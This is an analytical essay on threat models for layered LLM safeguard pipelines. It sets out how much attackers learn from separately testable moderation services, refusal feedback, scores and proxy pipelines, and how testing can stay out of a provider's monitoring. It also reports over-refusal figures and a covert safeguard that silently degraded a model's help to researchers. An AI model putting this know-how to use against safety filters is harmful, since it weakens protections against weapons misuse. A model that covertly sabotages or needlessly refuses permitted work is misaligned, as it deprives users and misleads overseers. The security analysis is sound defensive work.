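# Separable, semi-separable and inseparable access: threat models for layered LLM safeguards

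## What a safeguard pipeline is and what an attacker may know about it

A safeguard pipeline is a generative language model together with the filters that check its inputs and outputs. Developers of the most capable models build such pipelines to prevent misuse, above all requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Training alone does not prevent misuse, since models trained to refuse still comply with cleverly reworded requests. Anthropic uses a pipeline for its Claude models, with filters it calls Constitutional Classifiers, and OpenAI uses one for its GPT-5 models. How much protection a pipeline gives depends on how good its filters are and on what an attacker can find out about each part of it, which has been studied less.

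### One request from start to finish

A stage is any part of a pipeline that can stop a request, and a typical pipeline has three. First, a filter called an input classifier scores the request. If the score is low enough, the request goes to the model, which its developer has trained to decline harmful requests. If the model answers, an output classifier scores the answer before the user can read it.

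The output classifier may receive the answer without the request. Some pipelines instead use an exchange classifier, which evaluates the answer together with the conversation that produced it. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, adopted this design at Anthropic after testers got past an output-only filter with answers whose meaning was clear only when read with the request.

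McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2025), in *STACK*, write the basic rule as a formula. Let $q$ be the request, $m$ the model and $m(q)$ the model's answer. The input classifier $f_q$ and the output classifier $f_r$ each return a score between 0 and 1, and each has a threshold, $t_q$ and $t_r$. The user then receives

$$
\begin{cases} m(q) & \text{if } f_q(q) < t_q \text{ and } f_r(m(q)) < t_r,\\ \text{a rejection} & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}
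$$

Suppose the input and output classifiers both have a threshold of 0.5 (all scores here are invented). A user asks why bleach removes stains. The input classifier scores the question 0.08, the model writes a paragraph about oxidation, the output classifier scores the paragraph 0.11, and the user receives it. Another user asks for something the developer prohibits, in wording that looks innocent. The input classifier scores the request 0.31, so it passes, and the model complies. The output classifier scores the answer 0.83, so the pipeline returns a rejection instead. If the same user had asked bluntly, the input classifier might have scored the request 0.94, and the model would not have run.

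The pipeline has three stages, but the formula has only two tests because the model's own refusal needs no threshold. When the model declines, $m(q)$ is the refusal itself, which is harmless text that should score low and reach the user like any other answer. An unsuccessful request can therefore end in either the pipeline's rejection or a refusal the model wrote.

The second test is more complicated in real products because they show the answer while the model is still writing it. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) therefore trains its output classifier to predict at every token (the word or word fragment a model produces at each step) whether the complete answer would be harmful. The pipeline cuts the answer off as soon as the classifier's score crosses the threshold.

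### Thresholds and over-refusal

No classifier separates harmful from harmless text perfectly, so the scores of the two overlap. In the example, an output threshold of 0.9 would let through the prohibited answer, which scored 0.83, while a threshold of 0.1 would block the paragraph about bleach. Every setting trades missed attacks against over-refusal. The over-refusal rate is the share of harmless requests that the pipeline refuses. A pipeline that refused everything would be perfectly secure but useless, so a robustness figure means little without the over-refusal rate.

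Researchers deal with this by first setting an over-refusal rate. McKenzie and colleagues adjusted the thresholds of every pipeline they compared until each refused 15% of a set of harmless requests. They concede that this rate is impractically high for most uses, and it favors the defender in their tests. Sharma and colleagues set much tighter limits, as a working product requires. They tried combinations of the two thresholds and kept the pair that caught the most jailbreak attempts while adding at most half a percentage point of refusals on multi-turn conversations from WildChat, a public collection of real chats. The limit was 5% for single-turn WildChat requests and for added refusals on OR-Bench, a set of harmless questions that models often mistake for harmful ones.

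An early Anthropic prototype, tuned for robustness, refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, whereas a later version for a different set of prohibited topics added only 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate. Thresholds explain only part of that gap, since the developers had also broadened the list of permitted topics and the training data. A better classifier can refuse less traffic at the same level of robustness, which changing the threshold alone cannot do.

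Stacking stages makes over-refusal worse because any one stage can stop a request, and the increase can be larger than separate tests of the stages suggest. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, put seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, a small open-weight model, and sent the stack 100 harmless prompts written as counterparts to harmful ones. The bare model refused 8 of them. In separate tests, at least one safeguard refused 60 of the prompts, so the predicted total for the stack was 60. The stack refused 83, including 23 that no safeguard had refused alone. Two of the seven safeguards alter how the model generates its answer, so combining them produced refusals that neither had caused separately. Ordinary users ask fewer borderline questions than this test set contains, so the 83% refusal rate should not be read as a forecast for a real product.

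### Why developers stack the stages

The case for layering safeguards despite these drawbacks is defence in depth, the engineering practice of using several protections so that a system stays safe when some of them fail. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) calculates that ten protections would all fail together once in ten billion times if each failed independently one time in ten. If the same conditions defeat all ten, they fail together one time in ten, and nine of them add no safety.

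The usual picture is a stack of Swiss cheese slices, which the psychologist James Reason introduced to explain accidents. Each slice has holes, and harm gets through only where the holes of all the slices line up. *Layered AI Defenses Have Holes* (2025), the plain-language summary that McKenzie's group published with its paper, describes the layers as "arranged so the holes don't align". Whether they really are arranged that way is an empirical matter. For two layers that receive the same input, Alotaibi and Ahmed state the exact relation. If harmful inputs get past the first layer with probability $a$ and past the second with probability $b$, they get past both with probability

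$$
ab + \rho\, s_a s_b, \qquad \text{with } s_a = \sqrt{a(1-a)} \text{ and } s_b = \sqrt{b(1-b)}.
$$

Here $\rho$ is the correlation between the two layers' failures, and $s_a$ and $s_b$ are the standard deviations of each layer's result, with a miss counted as 1 and a catch as 0. If two layers each miss 10%, they jointly miss 1% when their failures are uncorrelated. With a correlation of 0.5 they jointly miss 5.5%, which is still better than one layer alone but more than five times the rate given by multiplying their individual miss rates.

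Measurements show that some pairs of filters fail almost independently, while others tend to miss the same inputs. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested filters that approve or block the actions of AI agents, using 560 actions that should be blocked. A fixed-rule text filter and a language-model judge together missed 1.3%, close to the 1.4% expected if their misses were independent. Two language-model judges, each missing 10.5% alone, together missed 5.2%, compared with the 1.1% expected under independence. Ordinary safeguard pipelines often use language models at every stage, so they are more like the pair of judges, but the comparison is loose because filtering chat differs from approving actions.

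It is harder to determine why the failures coincide. Yang could not separate the effect of a blind spot shared by the judges from the effect of some cases being hard for everyone. Alotaibi and Ahmed found that difficulty explained much of the association between safeguards, 71% of which disappeared once they controlled for how easily the Vicuna model, without safeguards, gave each kind of harmful answer. That figure excludes pairs containing the one strong filter, which blocked nearly everything. With that filter removed, the six remaining layers let through 57% of attacks aimed at the whole stack. The best single layer let through 65%, and measurements of each layer separately had predicted 47% for the six together, so combining them helped less than expected.

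Good layers can help a great deal. On a sample of prompts from Anthropic's testing programme, Sharma and colleagues found that attacks succeeded about 16% of the time against a model without safety training and 14% against one trained to refuse. Adding an input classifier cut the rate to 2%, and adding an output classifier as well cut it to 0.5%. I would not generalise about refusal training from the small gap between 16% and 14%, because many testers had altered the meaning of their questions to get past the filters, and the answers were then of little use even when the model gave them.

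The cheese metaphor is also weak here because it comes from accident research. *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents*, which discusses the metaphor in medicine, describes holes that open and close at random, with harm following when they happen to line up. Attackers search for the holes deliberately, and an attacker who learns which layer stopped the last attempt knows where to look next.

### What counts as a successful attack

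A threat model describes what an attacker wants, can do and knows. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, break it into criteria for success, a distribution of harmful goals, and the conditions under which the attacker works. Access to the stages of a pipeline is one of those conditions, and changing it can make the same pipeline look strong or weak.

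A jailbreak is a modified request that gets a harmful answer past the safeguards. Developers worry more about universal jailbreaks, which work across many requests, than about those that work on only one. Sharma and colleagues say this is because a person without expertise needs correct, detailed help at most steps of a long technical process, which a jailbreak that unlocks a single answer does not supply.

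The attack success rate is the share of harmful test requests for which an attack obtains a harmful answer. McKenzie and colleagues score each answer against the original request, which they write $q_0$, because a model can fully answer a disguised request without giving the attacker what they wanted. For example, an attacker who wants instructions for opening a particular lock might disguise the request as a question about the history of door hardware and receive an accurate essay on Victorian ironmongery. A separate language model judges the answer and sees $q_0$, but never the disguised version. Only answers with full marks for being both specific and convincing count as successes.

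Even with that settled, two attack success rates may not be comparable, because studies differ in how many attempts they allow and how they judge the answers. If a single try works 2% of the time, forty independent tries will produce at least one success about 55% of the time, and a study may report either number as its attack success rate. McKenzie and colleagues count a request as answered if any try succeeds, and the conventional attacks in their comparison had between 40 and 1,000 tries per request. Alotaibi and Ahmed had a person relabel 618 answers, mostly ones on which their automated judge had given an uncertain verdict or none. The person found 494 successful attacks, while the automated labels gave 402. Chouldechova and colleagues conclude that many published comparisons between systems or attack methods use figures that do not measure the same thing, and their warning also applies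 to comparisons between kinds of access.

### The two axes of access

McKenzie and colleagues describe an attacker's access by how well the attacker can tell the stages apart (separability) and how much the attacker sees of each stage. With black-box access, the attacker sees only a classifier's decision to accept or reject, or the text the model writes. White-box access also exposes internals, such as the exact scores or the weights, which are the learned numbers that determine how a model behaves.

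The axes are independent. A company may offer its moderation filter as a separate public service that returns only yes or no, so an attacker can test the filter alone without seeing inside it. Conversely, some model providers return the probabilities behind each generated token, which exposes part of the model's internals without necessarily revealing anything about which stage stopped a request.

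Separability comes in three degrees. Under separable access, the attacker can run each stage alone and see its result. Under semi-separable access, the attacker can query only the whole pipeline but can tell which stage stopped a request. Under inseparable access, the attacker sees only the result of the whole pipeline and learns nothing about the stages. The terms come from *STACK*, a 2025 paper by researchers at the AI safety research organisation FAR.AI and the UK government's AI Security Institute. The paper appeared in the AAAI conference proceedings in March 2026.

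An attacker can have different kinds of access to different systems. In the paper's main experiment, the attacker had semi-separable black-box access to the target, and attacks built for layered defences succeeded far more often than conventional ones. In a second experiment, the attacker had only inseparable black-box access to the target, but prepared the attack on a proxy pipeline, a stand-in that the attacker owned and could inspect at every stage.

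## Separable access: each component can be tested alone

Separable access means that the attacker can run each stage alone. In the notation of the pipeline formula, the attacker chooses any text $x$ and can learn whether $f_q(x) < t_q$, read the model's answer $m(x)$, or learn whether $f_r(x) < t_r$. This differs most from ordinary use at the output classifier. In a working pipeline, that classifier only receives $m(q)$, the model's answer to a request that the input classifier let through. With separable access, the attacker can write their own answer and submit it directly to the output classifier.

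McKenzie and colleagues call separable access the most challenging threat model to defend against, but point out that it is unrealistic if taken literally. The filters are meant to keep the model's harmful answers from the user. Someone who can run the model without them already has those answers and has no reason to defeat the filters.

An attacker would still have to get past the model's refusal training, but that was a weak obstacle in their tests, which used Qwen3-14B, a small open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download). Without filters, the three conventional attacks in their comparison got harmful answers to 62%, 99% and 100% of the requests in ClearHarm, a set of questions about weapons. With their best filters in place, all three attacks got none. A model with better refusal training would answer fewer harmful requests, but an attacker who could run it alone would still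 skip two of the three stages.

### Two readings that survive the objection

The definition still makes sense if the attacker can test only the filters, $f_q$ and $f_r$, alone and must go through the product to reach the model, $m$. This is partial separability. The attacker still needs the pipeline to get an answer, so getting past the filters is worth the effort, and the attacker can check a rewording against them before sending it to the product. McKenzie and colleagues have this case in mind when they note that companies often offer input and output classifiers as standalone services.

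Assuming separable access also makes sense if the attacker has full separable access to a different pipeline that resembles the target. The attacker develops an attack there and then tries it on the target. This works only to the extent that attacks transfer between the two systems.

A developer can keep its own filters private, but attackers can still build a similar pipeline from other people's models. Testing helps attackers only to the extent that the tested component behaves like the one in production, so it matters a great deal whether a real product uses a publicly available filter.

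### Moderation services and cloud guardrails

OpenAI offers a free moderation endpoint, a web service that takes text or images and returns a verdict. The text can be a user's request or a model's answer, so the service can act as either an input filter or an output filter, and no generative model has to run. The current version is based on GPT-4o, according to OpenAI's *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model*.

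This is probably not the filter that protects OpenAI's own most capable models. OpenAI presents it as a tool for developers to enforce their own policies, and doesn't claim in its guide that the same model screens requests to GPT-5. The service scores 13 categories, such as harassment, self-harm and violence, but none is specific to biological or chemical weapons, the misuse that model developers' strictest filters target.

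If a company builds a chatbot around the endpoint, however, the public filter is its production filter, and anyone with an OpenAI account can test it. Only the company's thresholds and its handling of flagged messages remain private. The endpoint can therefore be a serious exposure for this company even if it is harmless to another defender.

Mistral AI, a French developer, has been more open about the match. *Mistral Moderation API* (2024), which announced the company's moderation service, said that the same service handled moderation in Le Chat, its consumer chatbot. That statement is nearly two years old and concerns an earlier version. The current documentation, *Moderation & Guardrailing*, establishes a match for a different product, Custom Guardrails, which runs on the same classifier that customers can call alone. Custom Guardrails covers only the input stage, blocking a request before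 it reaches the model.

The original objection also partly applies to Mistral's guardrails, because they are optional. A customer who calls the model directly faces no guardrail unless they request one, so they have nothing to defeat. The guardrail protects the customer's application from its users, who cannot switch it off. Whether access is separable therefore depends on whether the attacker is the customer or a user of the application.

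Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells filters called guardrails through Bedrock, its service for running language models. Customers choose which topics to deny, which words to block and how strict the content filters should be. They can then submit any text to a guardrail, marked as input or output, without running a model, as AWS's *Use the ApplyGuardrail API in your application* (2026) explains. This lets them test the input and output filters separately. AWS had good reasons to allow this. Developers would struggle to set a filter's threshold if they could not test the filter alone, and AWS's *Use Guardrails for safeguarding generative AI applications* lists testing guardrails without running the model among the uses that the older, combined arrangement made difficult.

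Each such call needs the identifier of a configured guardrail, so an outsider should not ordinarily be able to test another company's, but can configure one from the same standard parts. Since June 2026, some of the filters can be tested without configuring a guardrail. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces a new API targeting agentic AI workflows* (2026) describes a service that runs individual checks for harmful content, attempted jailbreaks or personal data. AWS calls these checks Bedrock's safeguards, which suggests that they use the same classifiers as the guardrails in customers' products. Testing them gives no information about denied topics and word lists, which differ from customer to customer.

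### Open-weight guards and removable filters

A guard model is a language model trained to label text as safe or unsafe. Meta publishes the weights of one called Llama Guard, and Google publishes those of ShieldGemma. A single downloaded model can filter both requests and answers. Meta's *Llama Guard 3* instructs developers to give the guard only the user's message when it classifies a request, and both the message and the answer when it classifies an answer. In the second role, the guard is an exchange classifier.

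Some companies use these models unchanged. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, sells a gateway that passes traffic between applications and language models, with optional guardrails on prompts and responses. According to Cloudflare's *Usage considerations*, last updated in August 2026, those guardrails run on Llama Guard 3 8B, which Cloudflare also offers separately (*llama-guard-3-8b*). An outsider therefore knows which classifier checks both prompts and responses. Each customer chooses whether to flag, ignore or block matches in each hazard category, and those settings remain private. Snowflake, a data company, likewise said that Cortex Guard, its filter on model answers, used the older Llama Guard 2.

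Weak filters may be a bigger problem for such products than exposure. McKenzie and colleagues put several open-weight guards around Qwen3-14B and attacked each pipeline by rephrasing requests persuasively, without testing any component separately. The attack succeeded on 77% of the ClearHarm requests against Llama Guard 3 and on 13% against ShieldGemma. An attacker hardly needs to study a filter alone if attacks succeed as often as they did against Llama Guard 3. The test may be unfair to Llama Guard, because the researchers left the user's message blank when the guard judged answers, although Meta's instructions require it.

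The literal definition of separable access does hold for one kind of system, an open-weight model with a removable filter. Meta provides reference code that places Llama Guard before and after a language model, but the guard and the model are separate downloads, and no one has to run both. McKenzie and colleagues' pipeline is similar, since they built it entirely from public models and released the code. Anyone can test all three stages, and the filter they test is by construction the one in use. However, the filter can protect only a hosted copy that users reach through someone else's server, because anyone who has downloaded the model can run it without the filter.

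An attacker who wants information would not bother with the hosted copy, since the downloaded model gives the same answers. But McKenzie and colleagues mention that pipelines also guard against prompt injection, in which hidden instructions in a document or web page cause an AI agent to leak private data or take actions its owner has forbidden. Running the model at home does not give an attacker the company's data. The attacker has to get through the company's filters, so a downloaded copy of those filters is useful. The objection to separable access is therefore decisive only when the model's answer is all the attacker wants.

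When the attacker wants only the answer, the combination to worry about is a public filter around a private model that can do something freely available models cannot. If a freely available model could do the same, the attacker would use it instead. Among the documented cases, this combination appears when a company puts Llama Guard or a public moderation service in front of a closed frontier model and relies on it to stop dangerous requests.

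### Decisions, scores and weights

An attacker who can test a component alone may still see only its decisions. McKenzie and colleagues reserve "white-box" for an attacker who sees the numerical scores behind a decision and can compute how changes in the text would alter them, which requires the weights. Many public services offer a level of access between these two, because they return scores but don't release the weights.

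| Component tested alone | What the tester sees | Kind of access |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, called through Cloudflare | "Safe" or "unsafe", with the categories violated | Black-box |
| Configured guardrail on AWS | A decision, with confidence given as none, low, medium or high | Black-box with a rough score |
| Individual checks on AWS | Numeric severity and confidence scores | Scores without weights |
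| Moderation endpoint of OpenAI | A flag and a score from 0 to 1 for each category | Scores without weights |
| Moderation service of Mistral AI | A score for each category | Scores without weights |
| Llama Guard 3, downloaded | Everything, including the weights | White-box |

Llama Guard 3 appears twice because access depends on the attacker's position. An attacker has black-box access to the classifier through a web service, but full access when running it on their own computer. A defender who uses Llama Guard 3 should assume the attacker has full access.

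Scores help an attacker a lot, even without weights. Suppose a filter blocks anything scoring 0.5 or more, and three versions of a request score 0.94, 0.88 and 0.71 (again, invented numbers). All three would be blocked, and the attacker could tell that the third came closest to passing only if the service returned scores as well as decisions. McKenzie and colleagues had this problem when they ran an automated search against Claude Opus 4's input classifier. The search failed when it started from nothing, because the classifier blocked every attempt and the search couldn't tell which changes helped. It became useful only after the researchers had found a partial bypass by hand.

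McKenzie and colleagues' white-box attack needed less access than their definition allows. They prepared it on their own proxy pipeline using the classifiers' scores, without any calculations on the weights. Several public services come close to providing that access, including OpenAI's and Mistral's moderation services, which return similar kinds of scores for their public classifiers. But an attacker can learn little from those scores about a private production filter unless it behaves like the public classifiers.

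### Testing out of the defender's sight

A developer who hosts a whole pipeline can watch for attacks as they develop, because failed attempts leave records and an account that sends hundreds of variations on a forbidden question stands out. McKenzie and colleagues say they sent so many harmful requests during exploratory work on Claude Opus 4 that Anthropic would have banned their account if it had not approved the research beforehand. An attacker without such permission would have had to make far fewer attempts or keep finding new accounts.

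Attackers who run a component themselves can test it as often as they can afford, and nobody else keeps a record. This costs little. The final training runs on the researchers' proxy cost about $30 in rented computing, not counting earlier experiments. Once an attack is ready, using it gives the target's monitors little evidence. The attack in that experiment took 40 attempts per request, far fewer than developing one on the live system would require.

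Public moderation services leave the defender somewhat better off, because the provider still runs the classifier. OpenAI rate-limits its moderation model, according to its *Omni-moderation information for developers*. But OpenAI's *Your data* lists a 30-day retention period for abuse monitoring on its main text-generation services and none on the moderation endpoint. OpenAI may still hold account and usage data, which show how often a customer calls the service but not what the customer submits.

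Longer retention might not help much, because monitoring works by finding unusual behaviour and an attacker's use of a moderation service is not obviously unusual. Forums and chat companies send the service whatever their users write, so harmful text is normal traffic. A long run of similar messages about poisons would look suspicious in a chatbot's logs, but a moderation provider might reasonably take it for one customer's backlog of reported posts.

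Updates give the defender back some of the advantage. OpenAI and Mistral both plan to keep improving their moderation models and warn customers that scores may shift, so an attacker's findings can also go out of date. Cloudflare reserves the right to replace Llama Guard 3 in its guardrails, so an attacker's tests on a downloaded copy stay accurate only until Cloudflare switches models.

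## Semi-separable access: the attacker learns which component refused

Under semi-separable access, the attacker can query only the whole pipeline, not individual filters, but can tell which stage refused a request. McKenzie and colleagues consider this more realistic than separable access. Their example of a deployed system is Claude Opus 4 accessed through Anthropic's API, the interface through which software calls the model.

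In the notation of the pipeline formula, the attacker chooses a request $q$ and learns the value of

$$
s(q) = \begin{cases} \text{input classifier} & \text{if } f_q(q) \ge t_q,\\ \text{model} & \text{if } f_q(q) < t_q \text{ and } m(q) \text{ is a refusal},\\ \text{output classifier} & \text{if } f_q(q) < t_q,\ m(q) \text{ is an answer and } f_r(m(q)) \ge t_r,\\ \text{none} & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}
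$$

Sometimes the developer deliberately includes a field in the API's response that identifies which component refused. Otherwise the attacker may be able to infer this from the wording of the refusal or the time it took.

### Two limits on the attacker

The attacker can observe a later stage only when a request has passed the earlier ones. If the input classifier blocks a request, the attacker does not learn whether the model would have complied or whether the output classifier would have caught the answer. A strict input classifier therefore makes the later stages harder to study.

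The attacker also cannot submit text to the output classifier directly. They have to get the model to write the text they want to test, and the model may refuse or write something else. McKenzie and colleagues note that some APIs weaken this limit by letting the caller write the start of the model's answer. They assume their attacker lacks this feature, because a developer can easily disable it or monitor its use more closely.

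An exchange classifier also weakens the limit, because it reads the attacker's own words along with the answer. McKenzie and colleagues avoided exchange classifiers in their pipelines because they feared that wording that fooled the input classifier would fool the exchange classifier too. But output-only filters have their own weakness, and Anthropic adopted an exchange classifier after testers beat its output-only filter.

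These limits make an attack more expensive but still feasible. In McKenzie and colleagues' experiment, a typical search against the output classifier took 4.2 hours on a high-end graphics processor, compared with 3.5 for the input classifier. It needed far fewer steps, but each step was slow because the model had to write an answer first. All the searches together cost about $1,000. The limits explain only part of the gap between that and the $30 proxy attack, which could use the classifiers' scores and needed fewer runs.

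### Grades of feedback

Pipelines can differ in how much detail they give about a blocked request. Suppose the earlier hypothetical request was about biological weapons. Its innocent wording got it past the input classifier and the model, but the output classifier scored the answer 0.83 and blocked it.

| Feedback | What the attacker sees | What the attacker can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked or not | A rejection | Some stage objected, and it could be any of the three |
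| Stage | "Output classifier" | The request passed the input classifier and the model complied, so only the last stage is in the way |
| Policy category | "Biology" | A filter recognised the subject despite the innocent wording |
| Severity score | 0.83 | The score of the next attempt will show whether it came closer to passing |

An attacker with inseparable access gets only the information in the top row. A provider need not disclose the other grades in this order. It can give the category without the stage, or the stage without either of the other two. An attacker given only the category could not tell whether the request or the answer had revealed the subject.

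Scores also vary in precision. If the pipeline reported only "low", "medium" or "high", answers scoring 0.83 and 0.76 might both come back as "high", and the attacker would not know that the second was an improvement.

### What providers disclose on purpose

When one of Anthropic's safety classifiers declines a request, the API returns a normal response with the stop reason "refusal" and, usually, a policy category. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* lists five categories: cyber harm, biological harm, help with building competing AI models, attempts to extract the model's internal reasoning, and a general category for other violations. The category is empty when a refusal fits none of them. The response also includes a short explanation, but no severity score.

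Neither the stop reason nor the category identifies the stage that refused, but a customer can work out most of it. According to Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*, a refusal written by the model itself arrives as ordinary text without the special stop reason, so the customer can tell it from a classifier's block. The customer can also see whether a block came before any output or partway through the answer. If it came partway through, the request had already passed any check in front of the model. An attacker therefore learns how far the request got, but can't be sure which filter blocked it, because an exchange classifier reads both sides of the conversation.

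Anthropic has not always described this consistently. In a billing guide for Claude Fable 5, a model released in June 2026, Anthropic wrote that classifier blocks and the model's own refusals both produce the "refusal" stop reason. If so, a refusal with an empty category might have come from either. The guide seems to be older than the current documentation, because it lists only one possible fallback model, while the current documentation lists several.

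McKenzie and colleagues reported in 2025 that the Opus 4 API disclosed which component had refused. Their finding therefore still largely holds, and Anthropic now discloses more than it did then. Anthropic's *串流拒絕*, a Chinese translation of the streaming guide from the time of Claude Sonnet 4.5, shows a refusal code and warns developers that no further message comes with it. Anthropic added the category and the explanation later.

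Anthropic also bills customers for some requests that a classifier blocks before any output. It charges when the category is biology, competing models or reasoning extraction, but not when it is cyber harm. Anthropic says it charges to disrupt large-scale attempts to get around its safeguards, and it chose the billed categories because it measures few false positives in them. A single short request costs little, so the charge would deter an automated search with many thousands of attempts much more than a patient person typing by hand.

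Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud and discloses more about each block. Microsoft's *Guardrail annotations (classic)* describes separate results for the prompt and the completion (the model's answer). Each result covers hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm, with a severity level from "safe" to "high" and a flag for whether the filter blocked the text. Even without these annotations, an attacker could tell which stage was blocked, because a blocked prompt produces an error and a blocked completion ends with its own finish reason, as Microsoft explains elsewhere. If a customer's own word list blocks a prompt, the error can include the list's name, as in an example Microsoft published.

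Azure's annotations reveal more than semi-separable access requires, because they also accompany requests that pass. In Microsoft's example, the filter blocks text rated medium or high and allows text rated low. A customer whose prompt passes with a "low" rating knows that it was one level from being blocked, and sees the answer's rating in the same response.

Google Cloud, one of Google's two interfaces for its Gemini models, returns a "block reason" for a blocked prompt and a "finish reason" for a blocked response, according to Google's *Safety and content filters*. For responses, the adjustable filters also return two scores in each harm category, for how likely the text is to be harmful and how severe the harm would be. Google describes these scores as rounded to one decimal place, but its sample of a blocked response shows them to eight, with a probability of 0.95422274 for dangerous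 content. Scores that precise would let an attacker detect very small improvements in an attack. Google's fixed filters, which block material such as child sexual abuse content, return only a code.

Google's newer Interactions API reveals much less. Google's *Safety settings* guide describes a single "safety" error for both blocked inputs and blocked responses, with no harm category or score. Three other codes, for jailbreaks, prohibited content and blocklists, apply only to the input. An earlier version of the guide, which covered the older method of calling Gemini, described separate feedback for the prompt and the response. Google gives no security reason for the change and may have wanted a tidier interface. Google AI Studio, its tool for trying out prompts, still shows the category and probability of a block.

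| Interface | Stage | Policy category | Severity | Date of documentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude API | Classifier or model, and whether the answer had begun | Five, sometimes empty | None | Undated, describes billing as of September 2026 |
| Azure OpenAI | Prompt or completion | Yes | Four levels | Undated, covers API versions up to January 2025 |
| Gemini on Google Cloud | Prompt or response | Yes, for responses | Numeric scores | Undated, sample code uses Gemini 3.5 Flash |
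| Gemini Interactions API | Input for three error codes, unclear for "safety" | No | None | Undated, sample code uses an API revision of May 2026 |

An interface that gives less detail can be more dangerous than one that gives more. Azure and Google customers can adjust many of these filters, and Google leaves its adjustable ones off by default for Gemini 2.5 and later models. A customer learns little of value from the score of a filter they could switch off. The risk, as with AWS's guardrails, is that an attacker practises on the same filter before attacking someone else's application. Ordinary customers cannot switch off Anthropic's classifiers, so anyone who opens an account to attack them gets feedback directly from their target, though in less detail.

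### When the pipeline passes the request to another model

Rerouting is a harder case, because the pipeline neither rejects the request nor returns an answer from the model the user chose. Claude Fable 5 reroutes several kinds of flagged request. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reported at the model's release that requests about cybersecurity and biology went to a less powerful model. If users weren't told about the switch, an attacker might mistake the weaker model's answer for a successful attack.

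Anthropic tells users when it reroutes a flagged request to a weaker model. According to its *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, a notice explains that the model switched, and a label on the response gives the model that wrote it. The conversation stays with the weaker model until the user switches back. Users can also turn rerouting off, in which case a flagged request pauses the conversation. The same notices appear with two later models, Opus 5 and Opus 5.5. Anthropic promises in *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* that "all fallbacks are transparent" for both.

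API customers have to request rerouting. When it happens, the response identifies both models and the policy category that triggered the switch. Only a classifier can trigger a switch, so an attacker who sees one knows that a classifier caused it and that Fable 5 itself did not refuse. Rerouting therefore gives the attacker at least as much information as an ordinary refusal.

Even when no category is given, the choice of replacement model can reveal the subject of a request. Fable 5 currently sends biology and chemistry requests to Opus 5 and offensive cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8, so a user who sees Opus 4.8 take over can guess that the cyber classifier fired. The replacement reveals less with Opus 5.5, which sends both biology requests and requests about developing frontier models to Opus 5.

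One feature of the API gives the attacker less information. For about an hour after a switch, the API sends later requests in that conversation straight to the replacement model, provided the customer still has rerouting on. The response shows which model answered, but not whether the original model's classifiers would have blocked the new request. Anthropic introduced this feature to spare customers the cost of repeated refusals, so any obstacle to attackers is a side effect.

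Rerouting also makes the attack success rate harder to interpret. UK AISI's testing tool, Inspect, supports fallback models for Fable 5. If a tester turns them on and Opus 4.8 gives a harmful answer, the attack has obtained one from Anthropic's service without defeating Fable 5's safeguards. Testers therefore need to record which model answered and decide beforehand whether they are testing one model or the whole service.

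### The safeguard that Anthropic hid

Fable 5 launched with one safeguard that gave the user no notice. It applied to requests about developing frontier language models, such as building the infrastructure to train them. In the model's system card (its published safety documentation), quoted in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, Anthropic said that it would keep these requests with Fable 5 rather than hand them to another model, but would make Fable 5's help less effective, for example by altering the prompt or adjusting the model's internal activity while it worked.

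This hid even the most basic feedback, which is whether the pipeline had intervened. As Goldman pointed out, a user could receive a deliberately weakened answer without knowing it. Anthropic expected the measure to affect about 0.03% of traffic, but researchers objected strongly within hours of the release. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called the company "anti-science". Anthropic apologised and reversed the policy the next day.

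Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, reproduces Anthropic's explanation for hiding a safeguard. Anthropic said that users can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, which takes time. It could target a hidden one more narrowly, which allowed a faster release and very few false positives. Anthropic had acted on this security argument for secrecy, but concluded that it had made the wrong trade-off.

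Three months later, false positives no longer looked like a good reason to hide the safeguard. By September 2026, Anthropic counted frontier model development, where blocks were now visible, among the categories with few measured false positives. Anthropic's own measurement does not show whether the visible safeguard is as hard to get around as the hidden one.

### Why users need to know

Developers need some of this feedback to keep their software working. Claude's refusals arrive as successful responses, so a monitoring system that looks only for errors will miss them. Resending a refused request to the same model usually produces another refusal, whereas a request that failed because the server was overloaded may well succeed on a second try. The developer also has to remove or rewrite the turn that caused the refusal, or the conversation will keep failing. Well before Anthropic automated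 switching between models, it told developers who met frequent refusals with Sonnet 4.5 to try Sonnet 4, which had different restrictions.

A developer who knows which component refused a request can avoid fixing the wrong one. In two exchanges on Microsoft's support forum, customers had to ask Microsoft what had gone wrong. In August 2025, one customer had turned off Azure's content filters and was still getting refusals. Jha (2025), a moderator there, replied that the model itself was probably declining, in which case no change to the filters would have helped. In Rota and Varshney (2026), safe requests to a public-health information system were failing, and the moderator traced the errors to the built-in content filter, which the customer could adjust.

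The cause of a block can be even harder to find in Claude, because its classifiers check everything the model reads, including files, search results and the stored memory of earlier conversations. Text that the user never typed can therefore trigger a block. Even if the system reported the exact stage that refused, neither the user nor an attacker would learn from that which passage was responsible.

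False positives are common enough to matter. Anthropic says Fable 5's safeguards catch a large fraction of biology questions with both helpful and harmful uses, and it advises against using the model for professional biology research or drug development. Users can report mistaken blocks, and Anthropic uses the reports to narrow the classifiers. A hidden safeguard would produce few such reports, because affected users would not know it had acted.

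Users whose requests keep failing need to know which classifier is responsible before they apply for an exception, because Anthropic runs separate verification programmes for legitimate cybersecurity work and for life-sciences organisations. Each programme gives access to models under looser restrictions.

These needs justify some kinds of feedback more than others. Software has to know that a classifier blocked the request, and users need the category to appeal. A precise severity score helps customers who set their own thresholds, as on Google Cloud, but someone facing a fixed filter has little legitimate use for it, and it would help an attacker a lot. Anthropic's choice to give a category without a score therefore seems reasonable.

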